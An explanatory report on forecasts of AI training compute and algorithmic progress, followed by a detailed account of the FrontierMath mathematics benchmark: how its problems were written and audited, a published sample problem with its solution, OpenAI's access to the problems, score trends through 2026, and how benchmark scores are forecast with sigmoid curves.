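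Including error bars, the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training, and an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. All these estimates rely on benchmarks or similar tests, so they are too high if developers tune their models to the tests.

### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the gains by training small models with and without popular improvements. Most of the changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they improved it by less than a factor of ten. By contrast, the earlier estimate of threefold progress a year implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

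Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they varied the amount of compute. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. If the trend holds at the larger amounts of training compute used in 2023, the advantage grows to several hundredfold.

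Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training text also helps more at larger scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts its benefit at 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 and fourfold for models the size of Google's PaLM. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct to these two changes.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and Epoch AI's review suggests that better data may explain most of the progress.

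Compute and algorithmic progress may not be independent. If they aren't, a developer that stopped adding compute would also lose much of the expected gain from algorithms, so a shortage of chips or electricity would slow both. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of increasingly large modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage and no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary transformer.

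### When the same leap in effective compute would come

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

GPT-4 came out about 4.1 years after GPT-2. In that time, training compute grew 10,000-fold and algorithms improved about 88-fold, at threefold a year, so effective compute grew about 880,000-fold. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a second leap of that size takes log(880,000)/log(12), or 5.5 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would arrive in September 2028, a little over a year before raw compute alone would have grown another 10,000-fold. The largest training run would then use about 4e28 FLOP, a fifth of the 2e29 in Epoch AI's forecast, and better algorithms would make up the difference.

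Uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve has a limited effect on this date. A higher rate brings the next leap closer, but it also means that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which the next one has to match, was larger. If algorithms improve sixfold a year in both periods, the date moves to spring 2028, and at fiftyfold it moves to the end of 2027. With no algorithmic progress in either period, it moves to late 2029. A change in the rate over time would matter more. If algorithms improved threefold a year until GPT-4 and only 1.5-fold a year afterwards, the leap would come in late 2030.

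The calculation assumes that both growth rates hold until 2028. It also assumes that compute and algorithms can replace each other, although the gains that depend on scale partly contradict this. A third assumption is that the same multiple of effective compute always brings the same gain in capability. There is some reason to doubt that, because total loss falls by less with each step. The threefold rate comes mainly from pretraining, so it largely leaves out reinforcement learning and longer inference, which became the main way to improve models soon after Epoch AI published its forecast.

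### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as tests

Headline writers declared scaling dead in autumn 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model, in February 2025, and many observers found it disappointing. According to Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

"Hitting a wall" can mean that loss no longer falls as the formula predicts, but Epoch AI found hardly any public evidence of this. It can also mean that loss still falls but performance on tasks improves less than expected, which doesn't fit GPT-4.5's scores well. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 points higher on GPQA than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and 26 points higher on hard competition mathematics. Across models, a tenfold increase in compute had recently raised scores on these tests by 14 and 19 points, respectively, so GPT-4.5's gains match what roughly 25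 times the compute would bring. Epoch AI considered this consistent with the trend, but the check is loose because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute either model used.

The disappointment with GPT-4.5 makes more sense when the model is compared with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI built by applying reinforcement learning to a GPT-4o model. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 1.77, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and o1 scored 2.28. OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning than from a much larger pretraining run, at a small fraction of the training cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer costs more to produce.

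GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Transformer, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. It scored 2.65 on the same scale, 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 had scored half a year earlier. GPT-4.5 had scored 0.49 higher than the original GPT-4, which came out two years before it. Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate but scored 2.51, so more training compute did not guarantee a higher score.

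But OpenAI had practical reasons not to train a larger GPT-5. You estimated that the company had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a 1e27 FLOP run would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. It could wait another year for more chips or release a better reasoning model right away.

The compute forecast holds up fairly well after this episode. Reinforcement learning is part of training, and it uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out many attempts at each problem. A 2e29 FLOP run could use most of its compute this way, and the estimates of power and chips would hardly change. The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4 holds up less well, because the additional compute between those models went mainly into pretraining. Their history is therefore a weaker guide to what another factor of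 10,000 would achieve if developers used much of it for reinforcement learning.

Pretraining compute may also start growing again. You expected no new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. If the informal estimates of Claude Mythos's training compute are right, and most of that compute went into pretraining, Anthropic reached that size about a year sooner.

### The cost of reinforcement learning and longer inference

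The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning and longer inference are expensive ways to improve a model. In pretraining, the model receives a correction for every token it reads. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Longer inference adds to the cost of every question, while the developer pays for training only once.

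The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap largely because developers had spent so little on it before. Using ten times as much adds only 9% to the training budget if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but multiplies the budget by 5.5 if it starts at half. Developers seemed to be approaching that point in 2025, when Epoch AI's researchers said that post-training could probably not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, according to Transformer. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total supply of compute, unless developers take compute away from pretraining or from serving customers.

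*AI in 2030* is more optimistic about combining training and inference scaling. Epoch AI expected developers to expand both at similar rates, because a better-trained model can do more with the same inference compute. It also expected a model to use about as much compute answering questions over its lifetime as it used in training, and thought it unlikely that one would crowd out the other. Algorithmic progress also makes answers cheaper, for example when a smaller model reaches the same capability a year later.

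The cost argument is a good reason to expect progress to slow from its recent pace. Capability scores have risen about twice as fast since spring 2024 as before, and some of that speedup probably came from expanding reinforcement learning from almost nothing, which developers can do only once. The argument is a weaker reason to expect progress to fall below its pace before spring 2024, since developers can still increase pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference together as they get more chips.

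### AI-assisted research

AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. Faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research further. For this loop to accelerate without extra compute, each doubling of research effort has to more than double software efficiency. If the gain is smaller, each round of improvement is weaker than the last. The estimates in Epoch AI's review fall on both sides of this threshold.

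Many of those estimates assume that software improves threefold a year. A higher rate would mean that research yields more progress, which makes acceleration more likely, but gains that depend on scale make it less likely. AI systems could come up with many more ideas than people do, but some of the best may look modest until somebody tests them in a large training run. The transformer, for example, had only a small advantage in small experiments. A shortage of chips could therefore hold back automated researchers as well as human ones.

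Few studies have directly measured how much AI assistance speeds up AI research. *AI in 2030* uses a productivity gain of 10% to 20% as a starting point, based on randomised trials with software engineers, and acknowledges that other studies found negative effects. The engineers in those trials used Copilot, a coding assistant, from late 2023 onwards. Current tools can do far more, so the gain from them may be much larger. But programming is only one part of AI research, and faster programming helps less when researchers are waiting for chips.

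An effect of that size would hardly change the forecast. If AI assistance made algorithmic progress 20% faster from the end of 2026, the yearly rate would rise from threefold to about 3.7-fold, and the leap in effective compute would come about two months earlier. If it doubled the speed, to ninefold a year, the leap would come about six months earlier.

A larger acceleration should show up in capability scores, but the scores would be easy to misread. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability growth, and their method usually detected it within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. A correct alarm would leave the cause unclear, since a new training method or a much larger data centre could produce the same jump.

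## How FrontierMath works and what its scores have shown

By late 2024 the usual mathematics benchmarks could no longer show whether a new model was better than the last one, because the leading models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly in both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a much harder replacement in November 2024. It reported that none of six models from the leading developers, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved more than 2% of the problems. Less than two years later, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest part of the benchmark.

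Those two figures come from different problems and test conditions, and Epoch AI repaired a large share of the problems in between. Scores did rise, but the size and timing of the increase depend on how mathematicians wrote the problems, who had seen them, and how many were faulty.

### How mathematicians wrote the problems

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem had to be new and unpublished to avoid *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Each also needed an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. FrontierMath doesn't ask for proofs, because a person would have to read them.

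Authors also had to make the answers hard to guess. Most answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and someone who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Other mathematicians then checked every problem's answer, wording and difficulty, and looked for possible shortcuts.

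Besiroglu and colleagues also showed some of the harder problems to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Timothy Gowers said that they "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve", but that none were really in his own area. Terence Tao thought that, without a real expert in the field, the only practical way to solve them soon would be for a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in specialised knowledge, which a language model can pick up from the research literature more easily than a person can.

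According to *FrontierMath*, an encyclopaedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI planned three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 problems are at the level of an advanced undergraduate course or a hard competition, and should take a strong mathematician several hours. Tier 2 problems are at graduate level and should take a specialist about a day. Tier 3 problems resemble a small research project of several days. Authors and reviewers estimated these times but didn't measure them.

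By April 2025 o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, could solve around 20% of the questions, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then moved on to a fourth tier. Epoch AI invited mathematicians to a weekend symposium and asked each to bring a problem built around a technique from their own research. Colleagues in nearby fields helped them strengthen the problems against the strategies AI systems used, and a panel of judges assessed the problems. Epoch AI completed Tier 4 in mid-2025 with 50 problems, some of which could take an expert weeks to solve.

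The only human comparison comes from a small contest. Epoch AI gathered about 40 strong mathematics students and experts into eight teams and gave them 4.5 hours and internet access to work on 23 problems from the first three tiers. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and at least one team solved about 35% of them. The scores are low partly because the teams had little time, since a single Tier 3 problem is meant to take longer than the whole contest.

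### A sample problem

Epoch AI has published a few problems with their solutions in *FrontierMath problems*. One concerns a sequence of whole numbers that starts with 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each later term is the sum of the previous four after each is multiplied by a fixed number. The multipliers are huge, and the first is 198,130,309,625. The task is to find the smallest prime number p that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence is continuous in the *p-adic* sense.

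Continuity ordinarily means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. In p-adic continuity, two whole numbers count as close if a high power of p divides their difference. For p = 5, the numbers 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 625, or 5^4, while 1 and 2 are far apart. The sequence is continuous if terms at close positions always have close values.

To solve the problem, a mathematician turns the multipliers into an equation of the fourth degree, whose four roots determine every term of the sequence. The sequence is continuous if all four roots leave a remainder of 1 modulo p. In that case, the equation's coefficients must match those of (x − 1)^4 = 0, apart from multiples of p. Comparing two of the coefficients shows that p must divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621. The only prime that divides both is 9811, and it is the answer because it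 also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, as the problem requires.

A complete argument also has to rule out smaller primes for which the roots behave differently. A model that skips this step still gets full marks if it submits 9811, because the grading program checks only the final number.

### Test conditions

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* includes the full instructions that models receive. A model can reason at length and run Python code, with access to standard libraries for algebra and number theory. Each run can last up to 30 seconds, and nothing carries over to the next. The model has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens and must submit an answer in its next message if it reaches 660,000. It earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

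A standard score counts one attempt per problem, and allowing more attempts can raise it a great deal. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 with one attempt at each, and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. The gain shrank with every doubling of attempts, from 5.4 percentage points (one to two attempts) to 1.5 (16 to 32).

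The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and sets its limits during a test. Until November 2025, Epoch AI allowed models only a tenth as many tokens as it does now. In an experiment with the larger allowance, GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29%. Web search helps too. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved in any of Epoch AI's collected runs.

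Such differences probably explain much of the confusion over o3, the successor to o1. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the 180 problems then in the set. Epoch AI did not take part in that test, and its own later tests of o3 and the smaller o3-mini gave lower scores. OpenAI reported about 32% for o3-mini when the model could use Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better harness or let the models reason for longer, and it tested o3 on 180 problems while Epoch AI later used 290. OpenAI's figures may therefore be accurate for its models when given a lot of inference compute, but they were a poor guide to how those models would perform for customers.

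### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI can see all the problem statements and most of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors don't have the same access.

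The original announcement did not mention this. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and OpenAI gave it only shortly before presenting o3. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a supporter, but did not explain the company's ownership and access until January 2025. By then, OpenAI had used the problems to advertise o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

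Besiroglu later admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for transparency, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether the company has kept to it. A developer can also raise its score without training on a benchmark, by testing many versions of a model on it and keeping the changes that help.

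To test for this, Epoch AI keeps some *held-out problems*, which it withholds at least partly from OpenAI. If earlier access has inflated a model's score, the model should do worse on the held-out problems than on the others. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems but lacks the solutions to 53. In the original Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems.

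Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* applies this check to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

The Tier 4 percentages correspond to 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 11 of the 20 held-out problems. If access makes no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large is about 7% by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The chance is roughly 20% for the gap in Tiers 1 to 3. With only 53 held-out problems, the check in those tiers can reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more, so it can't exclude a modest advantage from access. The Tier 4 check is a better safeguard because OpenAI had not seen the statements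 of the held-out problems, and the model did better on those problems.

An earlier model shows the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were held-out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 even though Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's problems and solutions, which suggests that access doesn't help much.

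### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that when Tier 4 was new, in July 2025, the best model was o4-mini with 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. Several well-known models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, solved none. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no earlier model had solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

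In May 2026 Google DeepMind claimed 48% for its AI Co-mathematician, a research tool built on its Gemini models. Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that neither Epoch AI nor any other independent tester had described this as the record. A month later, Epoch AI replaced the problem set with a corrected version 2. Bogaart and colleagues reported 88% on the new Tier 4 for Claude Fable 5, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the company's own model.

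The table lists the leading scores. A dash means that a system has no score for that part or that its score was not a leading one.

| Version | Date | System | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first 119 problems) | November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | – | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 1 (first 180 problems) | December 2024 | o3 | 25.2% | – | OpenAI, via systems-analysis.ru |
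| 1 | July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3% | Wolf |
| 1 | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | Epoch AI |
| 1 | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| 1 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| 1 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | The Decoder |
| 1 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| 1 | May 2026 | AI Co-mathematician | – | 48% | Google DeepMind, via Tech Jack Solutions |
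| 2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Bogaart and colleagues |
| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | – | OpenAI, via systems-analysis.ru |
| 2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | OpenAI |

Test conditions varied even within one version. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because the usual connection for automated tests wasn't working. Server errors spoiled Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at three Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25% instead of 19%. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is the model's best score across settings that control how long it reasons.

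Even so, small differences in testing can't explain a rise from three solved Tier 4 problems to 15 in half a year. The jump between May and June 2026 is harder to interpret because both the model and the problems changed.

### The 2026 audit

A *label error* is a fault in a question or its reference answer that causes correct work to be marked wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained an error. They considered this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks.

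The sample was weaker evidence for this figure than it seemed. According to systems-analysis.ru, it contained only 35 problems, two of which had wrong reference answers. Two errors in 35 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. The reviewers also found six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. If none of these faults overlapped, 10 of the 35 problems, or 29%, were flawed.

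In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and conservatively allowed for errors in 10%. More faults turned up in January 2026. In one Tier 4 problem, the grading program had rejected correct answers from several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In a public sample problem, the printed question differed from the one its author intended, and several models had been solving the printed version.

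Epoch AI then used AI systems to help review the whole set. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it disclosed that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Bogaart and colleagues described the errors as small but critical. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar.

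Both results make sense if the faults affected all models about equally. Suppose correct work can't match a third of the test's answers, and two models would solve 60% and 90% of the problems on a sound test. On the faulty test, they would score 40% and 60%. The better model would still rank first, but its lead would shrink from 30 points to 20. A perfect model would score only 67%, and someone who saw scores level off there would wrongly conclude that AI had reached its limit.

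In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its runs from all models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that further attempts by the same models would not raise this above 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. A later audit changed or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers and left the other 57% unchanged.

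The exact match is partly a coincidence. Some of the errors probably did not prevent a model from giving the expected answer, and some sound problems were too hard for models in 2025. But if about a third of the problems had fatal errors in the question or answer key, those errors could explain nearly all of the gap between the estimated limit of 70% and a perfect score.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction for GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4. The audit changed or removed 19 of the tier's 50 problems, so about 30 of the 48 private ones were sound. The model solved 18 of the 48, which is at most about 60% of the sound ones. The repairs could account for up to 22 of the 50 points between its score and Claude Fable 5's. The rest would have to come from Claude Fable 5 being a better model, unless the repairs also made the problems easier.

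An audit that relies on AI to find errors could favour AI systems. If reviewers look mainly at problems where models disagree with the answer key, they will miss those where both give the same wrong answer. They might also remove a sound problem that models can't solve. Epoch AI's human review reduces this risk, and the removals could have had only a limited effect on scores. Even if all seven Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI removed had been sound, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had failed all of them, the models would have scored 83% and 75%.

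High scores are also evidence that the corrected answers are right. If an author's answer is a large number and is wrong, a model is very unlikely to give the same number unless it made the same mistake. Claude Fable 5 matched the answer key on 88% of Tier 4 without access to the solutions, which independently confirmed most of that key. The models Epoch AI tested for the November 2024 announcement each solved less than 2% of the problems, so their answers could confirm very little.

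### How much one problem counts

Version 2 of Tier 4 has 43 problems, but Epoch AI leaves the two public ones out of its main scores. Each of the remaining 41 is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of them, and Claude Fable 5's 88% means it solved 36.

A different set of 41 problems of the same kind would have given somewhat different results. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

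standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For Claude Fable 5, the standard error is the square root of 0.88 × 0.12/41, or about 5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from about 74% to 95%. This overlaps with GPT-6 Astra's interval, which runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. Tiers 1 to 3 have 285 private problems, so a score of 87% there has a standard error of about 2 points.

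When two models have attempted the same problems, comparing them on the problems that only one of them solved is better than checking whether their intervals overlap. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to have been solved by either one. With five such problems, the probability that the same model solved them all is 6% (2 × 1/2^5, since it could be either model). With six, it is 3%. A model therefore needs a lead of at least six problems, or about 15 points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

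GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by four problems, which could be chance. Claude Fable 5's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June was roughly five problems and could also be chance. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put GPT-5.5 at about 75%. GPT-6 Astra's ten-problem lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.2% in OpenAI's table, is very unlikely to be chance.

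Models can also get different results on the same problem from one run to the next. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems through the web application and six through the API, but not all the same six, so its performance was less stable than the equal scores suggested.

The small number of problems matters less for the long-term trend, because chance can't explain a rise from 6% to 88% of problems solved. It matters more for future comparisons. GPT-6 Astra left room for only one more correct answer, so no later model can beat it by the six problems needed for a clear lead. Tier 4 has thus reached *saturation*, the point at which a benchmark's best scores are too close to the maximum to separate the strongest systems. It can still show whether a smaller or cheaper model has caught up.

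### Right answers without the full mathematics

Mathematicians mostly write proofs, while FrontierMath rewards a correct final answer. A model could therefore earn full marks with methods that would not satisfy the reviewers of a mathematics journal. It might work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and calculate the result without knowing why the pattern holds, or it might rely on an unproved conjecture.

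The sample problem about the sequence shows how this could work. A solver who suspects that the equation has to match (x − 1)^4 = 0 can find 9811 by factorising two numbers, without proving that smaller primes fail. A program could also find the answer by calculating the sequence's remainders for one prime after another and looking for a pattern that repeats every p steps. It would check only about 200 primes before reaching 9811. Both methods skip the proof, but the solver still has to understand p-adic continuity well enough to turn it into something a computer can test.

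The best evidence on how often models take such shortcuts comes from mathematicians who have read their solutions. Several of them reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's work on Tier 4 in January 2026. According to The Decoder, their verdicts were mostly positive, though some criticised imprecise explanations. If the model had mainly been guessing patterns, the verdicts would probably have been worse. But the review covered one model and involved only a few people, and imprecise explanations can hide gaps that a proof would expose.

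GPT-5.4 Pro provides a clearer example of a shortcut. It solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that made much of the intended work unnecessary. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows web searches in some of its tests because the problems are unpublished. A human researcher who found the preprint would have used it too. The result is a good sign that the model can find and apply existing work, but the problem required less invention than its author had intended.

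In October 2025, Epoch AI reached a similar view of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model designed to reason for a long time. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the model used knowledge better and was more precise than before, but it had limited creativity and problems with citations. The best single-run scores on Tier 4 were still around 13% at the time.

Together, these reviews suggest that the shortcut objection is partly right. Broad knowledge and fast calculation probably make many FrontierMath problems easier for a model than for the specialists who estimated their difficulty. A score of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 therefore did not mean that a model could do half of a mathematician's work. GPT-5.4 Pro had that score, but it solved none of the problems when Epoch AI tried it on *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved questions.

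Shortcuts are a less convincing explanation for the scores of late 2026. Problem writers and judges had tried to make Tier 4 resistant to the methods AI systems were using, and a model needs more than a few lucky patterns to get 40 of 41 such problems right. There is also some evidence from outside the benchmark that AI can help write proofs. OpenAI published proofs of two results on prime numbers, obtained with GPT-6 Astra's help. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240.

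OpenAI chose which results to publish, so those results don't show how often the model produces a valid proof. Measuring that requires a benchmark that grades the proof itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced one in September 2026. The benchmark requires solutions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

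## Forecasting benchmark scores and checking the forecasts

In September 2025 Epoch AI tried to predict how far scores on FrontierMath and other benchmarks would rise by 2030. A month later, when the best model solved 29% of the problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI noted that its projection for those tiers reached 70% in the first half of 2026. The projection relied only on the shape that benchmark scores usually follow over time, not on a theory of how models learn mathematics.

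### From record scores to a curve

Epoch AI describes its method in the appendix to *AI in 2030*. It chose benchmarks that resemble real research work, such as SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported faults in public software projects. It collected scores from leaderboards and developers' announcements, then dropped every score that was not plausibly a record when it appeared, because a cheap model that matches an old record would only pull the curve down. But this filter favours lucky runs and generous test conditions. Some of the SWE-bench records, for instance, came from developers who had not published their full testing method.

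Next, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60% after correcting for guessing. The correction hardly changes FrontierMath scores because guessing almost never works there.

A benchmark's maximum score can be harder to set than its minimum. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, has no agreed maximum. Epoch AI counted a score of 1.5 as perfect, but the theoretical limits of the seven tasks average 1.82. The record at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which is 75% of Epoch AI's maximum and 62% of the average theoretical limit.

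Epoch AI then fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, to the records and their dates. A sigmoid is almost flat near 0%, climbs fastest at 50% and flattens again towards 100%. Only two numbers define it, the date it passes 50% and its steepness. It doesn't use training compute, data or algorithms as inputs.

The last step was to calculate a 90% prediction interval. It should contain nine out of ten future records if the curve has the right shape and those records scatter around it as past ones did. Epoch AI warned that the real uncertainty is larger because the interval doesn't account for anything that would change the trend.

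### Why forecasters use log-odds

A sigmoid becomes a straight line if the forecaster converts each score p into its *log-odds*:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the curve passes 50%, and k is the steepness. A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, 50% has 0 and 90% has 2.2, so the curve takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. Converting scores to log-odds also keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line through the raw scores would eventually go outside that range.

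Scores near zero are a poor basis for a forecast. On a test with 48 problems, going from one solved problem to two raises a model's log-odds by 0.71, while going from 24 to 25 raises them by only 0.08. One lucky answer therefore moves the curve almost nine times as much at the bottom of the scale as in the middle, and a score of zero has no log-odds. Low scores are also little help in predicting where a trend will end, because the first part of an S-curve looks much the same whether it will level off at 60% or at 100%. Epoch AI considered its method most reliable once scores had reached the middle of the range.

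### A worked forecast for Tier 4

Two records on the original version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which had 48 private problems, are enough to make a forecast by hand. o4-mini solved three of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 about six and a half months later, in late January 2026.

- July 2025: ln(3/45) = −2.71
- January 2026: ln(15/33) = −0.79
- Monthly rise: 1.92/6.5 = 0.295
- Still needed for 90%: 2.20 + 0.79 = 2.99
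- Time needed: 2.99/0.295 = 10.1 months

This forecast reaches 90% in late November 2026. A straight line through the raw scores would reach 90% in May 2027 and pass 100% in July.

The records between the two dates fit the curve well. The curve passes 14% in early October 2025. That month, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported a record of 10%, and GPT-5 Pro soon raised it to 13%. By mid-November the curve is at 19%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's score.

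The forecast is still sensitive to small changes in the scores. Using the round figure of 5% for July 2025 moves the date to late October 2026. If o4-mini had solved two problems, the date would be the beginning of October 2026, and if it had solved four, the date would be late January 2027. Allowing for chance in both scores gives a 95% range from about July 2026 to the start of 2029.

The best score on Tier 4 probably passed 90% between Claude Fable 5's result in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's in September, a few months earlier than forecast. Epoch AI had replaced the test in June, so the forecast, which was calculated from two data points, may be less accurate than it looks.

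### A ceiling below 100%

The 2026 audit left about 30 of the 48 original problems unchanged. If no model could match the reference answers to the others, the highest possible score on version 1 was 30/48, or 62.5%, so no model could have reached 90%. The curve passes 62.5% in early June 2026, so from then on it would have predicted impossible scores.

To allow for a ceiling, the forecaster can count only the 30 sound problems. o4-mini solved three of these (10%), and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (50%). The rise from 10% to 50% took six and a half months, so the rise from 50% to 90% should take another six and a half, ending in early August 2026.

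The table compares both curves with later scores. For version 1, the third column converts the share of sound problems back into a score out of 48.

| Date and version | Curve without a ceiling | Curve with a ceiling | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, version 1 | 43% | 40% | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| May 2026, version 1 | 57% | 49% | 48% (AI Co-mathematician) |
| June 2026, version 2 | 64% | 83% | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |
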